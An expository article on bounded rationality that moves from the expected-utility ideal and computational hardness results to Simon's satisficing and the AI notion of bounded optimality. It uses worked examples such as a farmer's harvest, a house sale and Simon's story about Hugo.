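# Bounded rationality, satisficing and bounded optimality as revisions of the rational-agent ideal

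## The rational-agent ideal and why no real agent can meet it

In the standard account of rational choice in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, the ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its information. No person, firm or machine can meet this ideal in a complex world, because finding the best action can take far more time and memory than any of them has. Since the 1950s, several theories have revised the ideal to suit agents with such limits. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon named the subject bounded rationality. In 1955 he said the task was to "replace the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the name now covers a wide range of accounts, some describing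 how people choose and others prescribing how they should.

The ideal is also neutral about ends, in that it sets a standard for how an agent pursues its ends but not for which ends it chooses. It is harder than it seems to tell whether the revised theories keep this neutrality when they drop the assumption of unlimited computing power, partly because "neutrality" can mean three different things.

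### Expected utility, and what it takes for granted

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them: a person, a company, a chess program. An outcome is a way things may turn out once the agent has acted. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

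$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

A farmer must either harvest today or wait a week for the grain to ripen. Harvesting today brings in a middling crop, which the farmer rates at 60. Waiting brings in a full crop, rated 100, if the week stays dry, and a mostly ruined one, rated 10, if it rains. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so the ideal farmer waits. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected utility of waiting falls to 55 and the ideal farmer harvests. The two options are equal at about 44 per cent. If the farmer waits on a 30 per cent chance and it rains, the choice was still rational. As Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so the ideal does not require omniscience.

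The sum is easy because the farmer starts with everything it needs. The list of options is complete. A real farmer could also cut the driest field and leave the rest, hire a second machine or sell the crop as it stands, and nobody has a full list of such possibilities. Every outcome of every option has a probability. The farmer's ranking of outcomes is complete, so the farmer either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. It is also consistent, which means, among other things, that the farmer never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The numbers do more than rank the outcomes. Rating the middling crop at 60, above the midpoint of 10 and 100, commits the farmer to preferring it to a coin toss between the full crop and the ruined one. The farmer also has time to finish the arithmetic before the weather changes.

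The ideal does not specify which outcomes an agent should prefer. A farmer who rated the ruined crop at 100 and the full one at 10 would still meet every demand in the last paragraph. Decision theorists can add restrictions, and versions of the model differ on whether to rule out some basic desires as irrational, according to a decision theory course chapter that is also titled *Bounded Rationality*.

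### Too many plans

Real decisions come in sequences. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. A machine that scored a billion plans a second would need $10^{11}$ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to score them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. These plans are fixed sequences that do not depend on what happens along the way. If each action has two possible outcomes and the agent can respond to them, a plan must specify an action at $2^{20} - 1$ decision points, or about a million, and the number of possible plans is a one followed by roughly a million zeros.

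A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make the best one hard to find. There are astronomically many routes between two cities, yet a satnav finds the shortest almost at once, because all the routes through a given junction share the rest of the problem and the device has to solve that part only once. The case against the ideal therefore requires a proof, or at least good reason to think, that no such shortcut exists in general. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it can be solved in principle but the time or memory required grows too fast to be available in practice. They usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length $n$ of the problem's description (such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, but not $2^n$).

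The evidence is strong for planning. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates the problem with a sand castle. The beach has four possible states, depending on whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. An agent with time for only two actions does better by building twice, which succeeds with probability 7/16, than by digging and then building, which succeeds with probability 3/8, even though a moat makes building more likely to succeed.

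With four states, anyone can check this by hand. But each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so fifty facts, which fit on a page, describe about $10^{15}$ of them. The satnav's method fails here because there are too many states. For problems in this compact form, Littman and colleagues report from their earlier work that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal with a required probability is "EXP-complete". This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and theorists have proved that the hardest of those have no polynomial-time method. Because the only good plans are sometimes too long to write down, the three turned to short plans. They found that even scoring a single fixed sequence of actions is about as hard as deciding whether a long logical formula is true for more than half of all possible settings of its variables, so the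 earlier assumption of a billion plans a second was generous.

Forming the right beliefs can be as hard as finding the right plan. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers decisions as small as the farmer's, with fixed options, states and utilities, and adds a signal. Suppose the farmer sees a forecast and knows exactly how the forecasting process works, but has no table of how likely each forecast is before a dry week or a wet one. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method picks the best action for every process and every forecast, unless one action is best whatever the state. (The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture about the kind of majority question just described.) The result applies to the farmer because waiting is better in a dry week and harvesting is better in a wet one. A forecast can leave the chance of rain arbitrarily close to the 44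 per cent at which the best action changes, so the choice can depend on a tiny difference that is hard to work out from the process. This can happen even with only two possible forecasts.

Settling for a roughly right answer helps only to a limited extent. A farmer who ignores all forecasts and harvests today gets at least 60 per cent of the best available payoff, because harvesting today yields 60 out of a possible 100 in a dry week and the most available in a wet one. Liu's second theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even slightly more than 60 per cent after every forecast from every process.

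Both of Liu's theorems concern the worst case, which limits what they imply about ordinary decisions. Liu notes that particular processes may be easy to read, and when the number of possible signals is modest, a method based on random sampling gets close to the best average payoff with high probability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds to the complaint that exact probabilistic updating is too hard by arguing that approximate updating still does better than leaving uncertainty out of the model. An agent therefore has no reason here to give up on probabilities, but it cannot have a general method that always delivers the choice the ideal demands.

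### How secure the hardness results are

Unlike the EXP-completeness result, Liu's theorems depend on an unproved assumption, the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick method for finding an answer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has published a proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. Fortnow also warns that P could equal NP through a method too slow ever to use, or that P ≠ NP could be true while existing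 programs cope well with the cases people care about.

A result from October 2026 shows how far apart theoretical and practical speed can be. OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis says that any method for deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. The new method beats exponential growth. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that even its better version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory. Fortnow also notes, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman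 problem of finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

### Computing the right choice eventually and computing it in time

An agent that has to act by a deadline can fail even on a problem of fixed size with a known method of solution. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the ideal, which they call perfect rationality, from calculative rationality. A perfectly rational agent does what maximizes expected utility at every instant. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started deliberating. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational because it will find the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

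Under tournament rules, such a program is a very bad player because it loses every game on time. An ideal player would take into account the clock as well as the position of the pieces. Russell and Subramanian make this point precise by describing an agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to what it does at that moment, where "still thinking" counts as doing nothing. A function is computable if some program eventually produces its outputs. It is feasible on a given machine if some program on that machine produces each output when it is due. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable, and in non-trivial environments the function that describes perfect rationality is usually not feasible.

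The same holds outside chess. A short essay on Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the person clear is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. A farmer who needs ten days to work out whether to harvest today will have delayed the harvest by then, whatever the answer is.

If an agent first works out how much to think about a decision, that calculation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian observe that it is often harder than the decision it was meant to speed up.

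### Three kinds of neutrality about ends

If the ideal has to change, it matters which parts of it change, and its neutrality about ends is really three claims.

On the most familiar view, rationality provides no basis for ranking or rejecting final ends, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Someone who wants above all else to own every stamp printed in 1931 is not reasoning badly by wanting that.

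Interchangeability of ends is a claim about machinery: the same reasoning machinery can serve any end without alteration. A saboteur in charge of the farm could take the farmer's sum, subtract each utility from 100 and run it again. The formula now favours harvesting today, by 40 to 27, because that is the surest way to prevent a full crop. (The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is a close relative, but it concerns which agents are possible and not whether one mechanism can switch between goals.)

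The ideal also requires an agent to have a complete and consistent ranking of ends, but it does not specify what that ranking should be. A person may rank tea, coffee and cocoa in any order, but cannot consistently prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.

A theorist can accept one of these claims and reject another. A chess program that plays well against the clock relies on shortcuts, such as rules of thumb about which moves to examine, and shortcuts that help it win would work badly in a variant where the aim is to lose. Ends are therefore not interchangeable for that program, but this implies nothing about whether winning is a better end than losing. A moralist may hold that cruelty is an irrational end and still admit that ordinary planning methods would serve it very well. One can also reject the demand on form separately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete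 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and a theorist can accept that without any view about which outcomes should rank highest.

It is not obvious where an artificial agent's ends are specified. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the finished program need not represent it. Giving such an agent a new end could then mean writing a new program.

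### Four revisions

Simon's own proposal was satisficing, in which the agent searches until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, the threshold for a satisfactory outcome, and then takes that option. Russell and Subramanian defend bounded optimality, a standard that requires the best program instead of the best action. An agent meets this standard if no other program that its machine can run would score higher in the same task environment (an environment together with the utility function that scores performance in it). Resource rationality, from cognitive science, explains human thinking as a good use of limited computation. On this view, some habits that look like errors are sensible ways to save computation. Supporters of ecological rationality judge a decision rule by how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it, and they doubt that decisions should be judged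 against an optimum at all.

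## Simon's satisficing

Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), though he wrote only of "satisfactory" pay-offs there. The verb "satisfice" followed in 1956, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) dates the first appearance of the phrase "bounded rationality" to 1957. The 1955 paper attracted little attention at first, with only 35 citations up to 1969, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of later research.

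Simon objected to the standard models on empirical grounds. He saw no evidence that people make, or could make, the calculations these models require when a choice is at all complex. He could not rule out that the unconscious mind is better at them than the conscious one, but he saw no reason to build a theory on that possibility. He proposed treating limited computing power as a fact an agent has to adapt to, much as an animal has to adapt to its top running speed.

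### Good enough, defined

Simon's model starts by distinguishing all the options an agent has from the usually much smaller set it considers. A farmer who weighs harvesting today against waiting a week, and never thinks of cutting only the driest field, is choosing from the smaller set.

Each option $a$ can lead to any of a set of outcomes $S_a$. The pay-off function $V$ takes only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term from psychology that Artinger and colleagues trace to German work of 1931. The agent first looks for a set of outcomes $S'$ that are all satisfactory, and then for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set:

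$$V(s) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s \in S', \qquad S_a \subseteq S'$$

If the farmer's aspiration level is 60, the satisficing farmer harvests today, because that guarantees the middling crop, rated 60, while waiting could end in a ruined crop. This holds even when the chance of rain is 30 per cent, although waiting then has an expected utility of 73 and harvesting only 60. The farmer gives up 13 points on average in that case, but never has to estimate the chance of rain.

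With an aspiration level of 80, neither option qualifies. The rule does not guarantee that any option will qualify, and it does not determine which to choose when several do.

The basic rule also excludes any option that could have a bad outcome, however unlikely. An earlier draft, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), lists some milder versions. The agent could accept an option whose expected pay-off reaches a threshold, or one whose chance of falling short stays within some limit. Under the second version, a farmer who wanted 80 and could accept a 30 per cent risk of missing it would wait. Both versions need probabilities, which the basic rule does not, and Simon left them out of the published paper.

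An obvious objection to satisficing is that people prefer a better option to one that is merely acceptable. In Simon's example from the 1950s, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both pass, yet any sensible seller prefers the larger. Simon replied that offers may arrive separately, and a seller who has to answer each one before seeing the next can't compare them. If several arrive on the same day, his seller takes the highest. He added that when extra money beyond some point adds little to a person's satisfaction, a function with only two values, acceptable and unacceptable, is a fair approximation to what the person wants. Simon limited each reply to a particular class of situations, and neither covers a seller who cares about every dollar and can look at all the offers at once.

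### Looking for a good move

Satisficing saves work because the agent can leave most of the problem unexamined. The agent begins with a rough idea of where each option might lead, identifies some satisfactory outcomes, and gathers information only about options that might lead to them.

Simon thought chess players satisfice. On the twentieth move, White has in mind some positions that are clearly won. White picks a move that would reach one of them if Black played along, and then checks Black's other replies. If one of those replies lets Black escape, White drops the move and tries another, so White never needs to know which move is best.

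Simon tried this on two middle-game positions to see how much search it could save. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, has about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, at roughly 32 legal moves per turn. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. Two positions are a small sample, and probably a favourable one, because Simon's draft described them as combinations, which are sequences where one player's threats leave the other few sensible replies. Later research gave a similar figure for ordinary expert play. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) reported from studies begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that strong players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

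Savings on this scale depend on a chess player's ability to recognize many won positions without playing them out. Experts can do this because they remember a very large number of patterns of pieces. In a game without recognizable signs of winning, the same procedure would save much less.

A threshold does not make every problem easy. The planning problem that Littman and colleagues reported to be EXP-complete is about finding a good enough plan, not the best one. A satisficer that insists on a fixed level can therefore face as hard a problem as a maximizer in the worst case. A satisficer does better when acceptable options are common, because it can stop at the first one it finds, but it needs to be able to lower its level when they are rare.

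### Several values with no common measure

Expected utility requires a single number for each outcome. Simon thought that people often pursue several values that they have no way of converting into one another, as when someone compares jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. He replaced the single number with a list, $V_1(s), V_2(s), \dots, V_n(s)$, and gave each item on the list its own aspiration level $k_i$. An outcome is satisfactory if it reaches every level:

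$$V_i(s) \geq k_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The search then proceeds as before. Suppose an applicant wants a salary of at least $50,000 and a commute of at most 30 minutes. Job A pays $42,000 and has a 50-minute commute, so it fails both requirements. Job B pays $47,000 and has a 20-minute commute, so it fails on salary. Job C pays $55,000 and has a 25-minute commute, so the applicant takes it without deciding how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth.

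Here satisficing drops the ideal's demand for a complete ranking of outcomes, so it changes the form an agent's ends must take as well as how the agent pursues them. Simon's applicant can rank salaries and commutes separately, but may have no view on whether one job is better than another with more pay and a longer commute. Like the ideal, satisficing doesn't restrict what the ends are, so the applicant could instead care about prestige or the distance to the sea.

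Simon applied the same rule to group decisions and to decisions under uncertainty. In a group, each member's pay-off is one item on the list, so an option is satisfactory if every member can accept it. Under uncertainty, each possible consequence of an option is an item, and setting the same level for every item means requiring a guaranteed minimum. The standard theory needs some way to add the items up in these cases, such as weighting them by probability.

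Satisficing can still require something like the missing exchange rate, however. Suppose that job C has gone and the remaining alternative, job D, pays $55,000 with a 60-minute commute. No job now passes, so the applicant has to relax a requirement. Lowering the salary level to $45,000 leads to job B, while accepting an hour's commute leads to job D. Simon gave no rule for which level to relax first. Any such rule partly settles how the applicant trades salary against commuting time, though it requires much less of the applicant than a full set of weights.

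### How aspirations move

Simon gave only a short account of how aspiration levels change, which he called a "vague principle". An agent becomes more demanding when satisfactory options are easy to find and less demanding when they are hard to find. Someone looking for a flat in a town with forty acceptable ones gets pickier until only a few qualify. If none is acceptable, repeated disappointment lowers their standards until one is. This solves most of the problems with the basic rule, because falling aspirations tend to ensure that there is something to choose and rising ones narrow the field to a few options. When options come up one at a time, the agent takes the first satisfactory one.

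An agent can also respond to failure by searching for more options. Simon called agents more persistent the more they rely on this rather than on lowering their aspirations. He had some informal evidence that people do search this way. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the given options, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

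### Selling a house in three days

In an appendix, Simon used the house sale to examine where a falling aspiration level should be set. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, takes the highest offer above it if there is one, and otherwise waits. He showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting and then setting the best prices on all later days. If there is a last day, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from it.

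Suppose that one offer arrives each day for three days. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell on day three. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two only offers above $15,000 are worth taking. Half of all offers are above that price, and those average $17,500. A seller who reaches day two can therefore expect

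$$0.5 \times 17{,}500 + 0.5 \times 15{,}000 = 16{,}250$$

That makes $16,250 the best acceptance price for day one. An offer beats it with probability 0.375 and then averages $18,125, so the whole sale is worth

$$0.375 \times 18{,}125 + 0.625 \times 16{,}250 \approx 16{,}953$$

A satisficer who would accept $15,000 or more on either of the first two days averages $16,875 without doing this arithmetic, only $78 less. The table shows that other sellers do worse.

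| Seller's policy | Acceptance price, day one | Acceptance price, day two | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | $16,250 | $15,000 | $16,953 |
| Fixed aspiration of $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $16,875 |
| High aspiration that falls | $19,000 | $15,000 | $16,575 |
| Fixed aspiration of $19,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |
| First offer | Any | None needed | $15,000 |

A seller who holds out for $19,000 turns down nine offers in ten, and 81 per cent of the time ends up taking whatever is offered on day three. Lowering the minimum to $15,000 on day two recovers about two-thirds of the loss.

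A satisficer needs to know only the current acceptance price and the offer in hand, whereas finding the optimal prices requires knowing how likely each offer is on every remaining day. But the $15,000 acceptance price does well in this example because it happens to be the midpoint of the offers. In a weaker market, with offers between $10,000 and $14,000, a seller who held out for $15,000 would always sell on day three, for $12,000 on average, compared with about $12,781 under the optimal policy.

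Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts rather than holding out, "without ever making probability calculations". In the weak market, dropping to $12,000 on day two would raise the average to $12,500. The satisficer still needs some information about the market, but can get it from the offers as they come in.

### Missing costs and missing weights

This example assumes that waiting costs nothing. If each extra day instead cost the seller $500, the optimal acceptance prices would fall to about $15,513 on day one and $14,500 on day two. A seller who does not know the daily cost cannot calculate either price.

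Simon accepted that an agent who could measure both pay-offs and search costs in money would have an optimal amount of searching to do. One could then judge whether a more persistent agent was more rational than a less persistent one. His central claim is that real agents generally know neither what their search will cost nor how to weigh their different values against one another. Simon said that his simpler models were useful "precisely because of these limitations".

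This goes further than saying that the best choice is hard to compute. A faster computer would help a seller who knows the market but is slow at arithmetic, but not one who has no idea what next week's offers will be. The job applicant with no exchange rate between money and time has a more basic problem, because there may be no single best job for any computer to find.

How often agents are in this position is an empirical question, and Simon's words "in general" allow for exceptions. A firm that sells hundreds of similar houses a year can estimate the spread of offers and the cost of delay, so the optimal policy may be worth calculating. Most people sell a house only a few times in their lives and have much less to base such estimates on.

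Simon allowed for standards higher than satisficing. He wrote that an agent may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which adjusting aspirations is itself rational in some sense. He added that judging whether one decision procedure is more rational than another usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. He wanted theorists to make clear which level they were discussing.

### A maze with food in it

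The 1955 paper was mainly about the agent, and in it Simon promised a sequel about the agent's surroundings. The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), introduced the word "satisfice". Simon argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize, and he asked how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still account for observed adaptive behaviour. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he described the resulting model as a practicable design for a creature that survives and meets many needs at a satisfactory level without superhuman powers of computation.

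He also turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints. Hugo lives alone in a castle of long, windowless rooms. Each room has four or five glass doors that lead onward and none that lead back. Most rooms hold little more than a chair, but a few hold a meal. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through each door. If he sees no food, he walks into another room and looks again. When he sees food, he heads straight for it.

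Whether such a simple routine keeps anyone alive depends on the castle. Suppose that every room has four exits, that Hugo can see five rooms ahead along every route, that no two routes meet, and that one room in 5,000 holds a meal. Each time he enters a room, $4^5 = 1{,}024$ others come into view for the first time. The chance that at least one of them has food is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.185$$

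On average, then, he sees a meal after five or six rooms, or just under an hour at ten minutes a room. The chance that he walks for four hours without seeing one is less than 1 in 100. If he could see only the next room through each door, just four new rooms would come into view at each step. He would need to pass through about 1,250 rooms on average, or almost nine days of nonstop walking, and would probably starve. *4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer simulation loosely based on the 1956 paper, also shows how important vision is when food is rare.

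Hugo's method works because of how far he can see, how common food is and how long he can go without it. He needs no map of the castle and no utility function over meals. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) points out that Simon saw a similarity between this account and Grey Walter's robots. Miłkowski finds this surprising because Simon is usually associated with symbolic models of the mind. He reads Simon's method as always needing both the environment to which the agent adapts and the inner machinery that limits the adaptation and stays the same across environments.

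Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described the central nervous system as a processor that handles matters one after another for an organism with many needs. It therefore needs a way to end each goal, so that no single goal takes over, and a way to interrupt when an urgent need arises. A goal can end when the organism reaches a level that counts as enough. Early in the story, Hugo spends about three hours a day looking for food and two eating it. Because he stops looking once he has eaten, he has ten hours left for wandering and daydreaming.

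This arrangement breaks down when his aspirations rise. One day he passes up a table because the bread is rye and he has begun to imagine French bread. Then he wants ripe olives, and later he starts avoiding rooms whose murals he dislikes. Soon the search takes almost all of his waking time. He awards points to each day's meals and plans menus that would take ten or fifteen hours to find, while his daily scores fall. He goes back to eating whatever turns up only when he is close to collapse, and soon he cautiously begins to choose again.

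This story exposes a gap in Simon's 1955 account, though it is not evidence about how people behave. Simon described the direction in which aspirations move but not how fast they move. Hugo's aspiration level eventually falls, as the principle implies, but only after months of misery.

### The choice and the procedure behind it

In 1976, Simon distinguished substantive from procedural rationality, a distinction that explains why he cared so much about how agents search. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

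Simon's example of substantive rationality is the cheapest adequate diet. Given the prices, the contents of each food and the nutritional limits, the right diet is the same whoever is choosing. On this definition, rational behaviour depends on the agent only through the agent's goals, which are taken as given. An economist who assumes this kind of rationality can work out what a firm will do from its goal and its market, without any psychology. A psychologist interested in procedural rationality asks how someone would find the diet.

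The distinction matters most when nobody can compute the best answer. A large travelling salesman problem has a shortest tour, but there are far too many tours to check. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure can find with acceptable effort. A useful theory for such a problem has to describe efficient ways to find good tours.

Some economists thought they could ignore procedures. Artinger and colleagues quote Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are accurate enough. Simon replied, in effect, that the predictions often fail too. He cited experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70 per cent of the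 time, which makes them right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ per cent of the time. To predict their guesses, one has to know that they are looking for a pattern.

By 1976 Simon had broadened "satisficing" to cover two ways of handling an intractable problem. An analyst can keep a realistic model and settle for a satisfactory answer, or simplify the model until its optimum is computable. He and three colleagues had taken the second course when they devised a rule for setting a factory's production level from one period to the next. They approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function, so a manager needed only the average forecast of future demand, not the full range of possibilities. The rule was optimal in the simplified model, but they hoped only that it would be good in the real factory. Simon granted that one can describe such methods as optimizing if one puts a price on computation,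 but he thought the important difference remained, because the task was now to devise a workable procedure.

Simon called computational mathematics a normative theory of procedural rationality because it compares methods by the computing time they need. This makes it possible to compare two methods for the same problem, but it doesn't provide a general test of "appropriate deliberation" for an agent that thinks with a particular machine and faces many different problems.

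## Bounded optimality: choosing the best program instead of the best action

Simon's 1976 account lacked a general test of good deliberation. Artificial intelligence researchers proposed one, bounded optimality, which ranks programs instead of single decisions. They developed it in stages, starting with the idea that expected-utility calculations should account for the time and computation that thinking uses.

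### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I is ordinary expected-utility maximization, which ignores the resources used in reasoning. Type II, in the 1971 definition that Russell and Subramanian quote, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Good discussed how this might work in chess. A chess program expands a position by listing the legal moves and estimating how good the results are, then works back from those estimates to a first move. With a time limit on each move, it can expand only a small fraction of the positions ahead, so it matters which ones it expands. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a type II program runs the search that leads to the best move, out of all the searches that finish in time.

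This is a very demanding standard. To be certain of choosing the best search, the program would have to know what every possible search would find, and learning that would take far longer than doing one of them. Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical rule for choosing which positions to expand, but it was far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian doubt that a type II agent could justify using such a rule, since for any single decision some other search would have been better.

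Metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop, is the practical version of Good's idea. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, divides the value of a computation into the expected utility of the best action available afterwards and the utility lost through the computation itself. Such losses can come from delay, or from a doctor's difficulty in following the reasoning behind a machine's advice. Further computation is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the additional loss.

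Suppose a diagnostic program in an intensive-care unit favours a treatment with an expected utility of 70. Another minute of computing has a 40 per cent chance of finding a treatment with an expected utility of 90, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected improvement is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If a minute's delay lowers expected utility by 5, the program should continue, but if it lowers it by 10, the doctor should act on the current advice. A computation that cannot change the decision has an expected improvement of zero, so by this measure it never justifies a delay.

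Horvitz pointed out that under time pressure a crude method can have a higher expected value than a full probabilistic analysis, even when its answer is known to be worse. In such cases, Bayesian decision theory itself justifies using rules of thumb.

Human chess players are good at limiting their computation in this way. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, observes that a person looks ahead along a few dozen lines of play at most, out of billions, and wastes no time planning how to exploit stupid replies the opponent is unlikely to make. In the late 1980s, Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general way for a program to estimate how much each possible computation would help. They did part of the metareasoning in advance so that the estimates took little computation during play. Russell reports very good results in game search, and thinks the same principle can replace the separate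 algorithms that engineers write for two-player games, games with dice and planning problems.

These methods only approximate type II rationality, however. Russell had helped invent some of them, but in 1995 he and Subramanian saw no reason to think the approximations were optimal in any sense.

### From one decision to a lifetime of them

Horvitz's 1987 paper introduced the phrase "bounded optimality" to the field. According to Russell and Subramanian, the intuitive idea was already spreading by then. Horvitz used the phrase to mean getting the most value out of computation, given assumptions about the problems a system can expect and the resources it has for reasoning. This definition covers several standards, depending on what one holds fixed.

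In the narrowest version, the system has a set of strategies, one of which is to stop computing and act. For the current problem, it picks the strategy and the amount of computing with the highest expected value after accounting for the resources that computing uses. A broader version compares whole agents over a period of time. Each agent's score is the sum, across all types of problem, of how often the type comes up multiplied by how well the agent would handle it.

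Which program is best can depend on the mix of cases it will face. Suppose that one diagnostic system is accurate but slow, scoring 9 on routine cases and 2 on emergencies, while a faster one scores 8 and 7. In a clinic where 95 per cent of cases are routine, the slow system averages 8.65 and the fast one 7.95. In a hospital where half the cases are emergencies, the averages are 5.5 and 7.5. Looking at one case at a time would therefore not settle which system to install.

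Horvitz had several reservations about bounded optimality. It may not be well defined in every setting, partly because another layer of metareasoning could change the decision about what to compute. Checking during an urgent decision that one's reasoning is optimal would also take time and make the answer less valuable, so designers would usually have to do such checks beforehand, and then only in part. Showing that a system is bounded-optimal requires proving that no method could do better with the same information and computing power. Without such a proof, one can only compare agents that choose from a known list of strategies.

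### Four standards, and a complaint about Simon

Russell and Subramanian set out four standards that a theory of intelligent agents might adopt. Two of them, perfect and calculative rationality, appeared earlier in the contrast between a perfect chess player and a program that finds the right move long after its time has run out. A third, metalevel rationality, is their name for type II rationality.

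| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant | Usually beyond any real machine |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carry out the best combination of computations and action | Choosing the computations also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision |
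| Bounded optimality | Run the best program its machine can run | Someone has to find that program |

They argue that the first three standards apply to the wrong thing. Designers control actions and computations only indirectly, by writing the programs that generate them. A standard that applies to programs therefore cannot require anything that no program could do.

Simon's work does not appear in the table because Russell and Subramanian thought it offered no general framework for prescribing how a limited agent should decide. They saw some value in satisficing as a description of how people and organizations do decide. For certain problems one could calculate the best aspiration level, but the design of the agent stayed fixed. When Simon worked out the best acceptance prices for a house seller, for example, he assumed that the seller would set one each day. Horvitz objected on more practical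 grounds that a simple satisficing method might perform far worse than a more sophisticated analysis, and that the losses could be serious where the stakes are high.

Simon argued for satisficing mainly because real agents generally do not know how likely further search is to find something better or how much effort it would take. This problem remains under bounded optimality. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the agent need not know these things, but its designer must know them or have some way of learning them. Otherwise, a best program still exists by the framework's standard, but nobody can identify it.

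### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's agent function $f$, which links what an agent has perceived to what it does, leaves out how the agent produces that behaviour. To produce it, a program $l$ has to run on an architecture $M$, meaning a machine with a particular speed and memory. At each step the machine takes in the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action. $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the agent function that results from running $l$ on $M$. The feasible set contains every agent function that some program can produce on that machine:

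$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f : f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \ \text{for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

An agent running in an environment $E$ brings about a history of states, and the utility function $U$, which the designer supplies from outside the agent, gives that history a number. If the agent could face any of a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, its score is the average over them, with each environment $E$ weighted by its probability $p(E)$:

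$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\; U\big(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E)\big)$$

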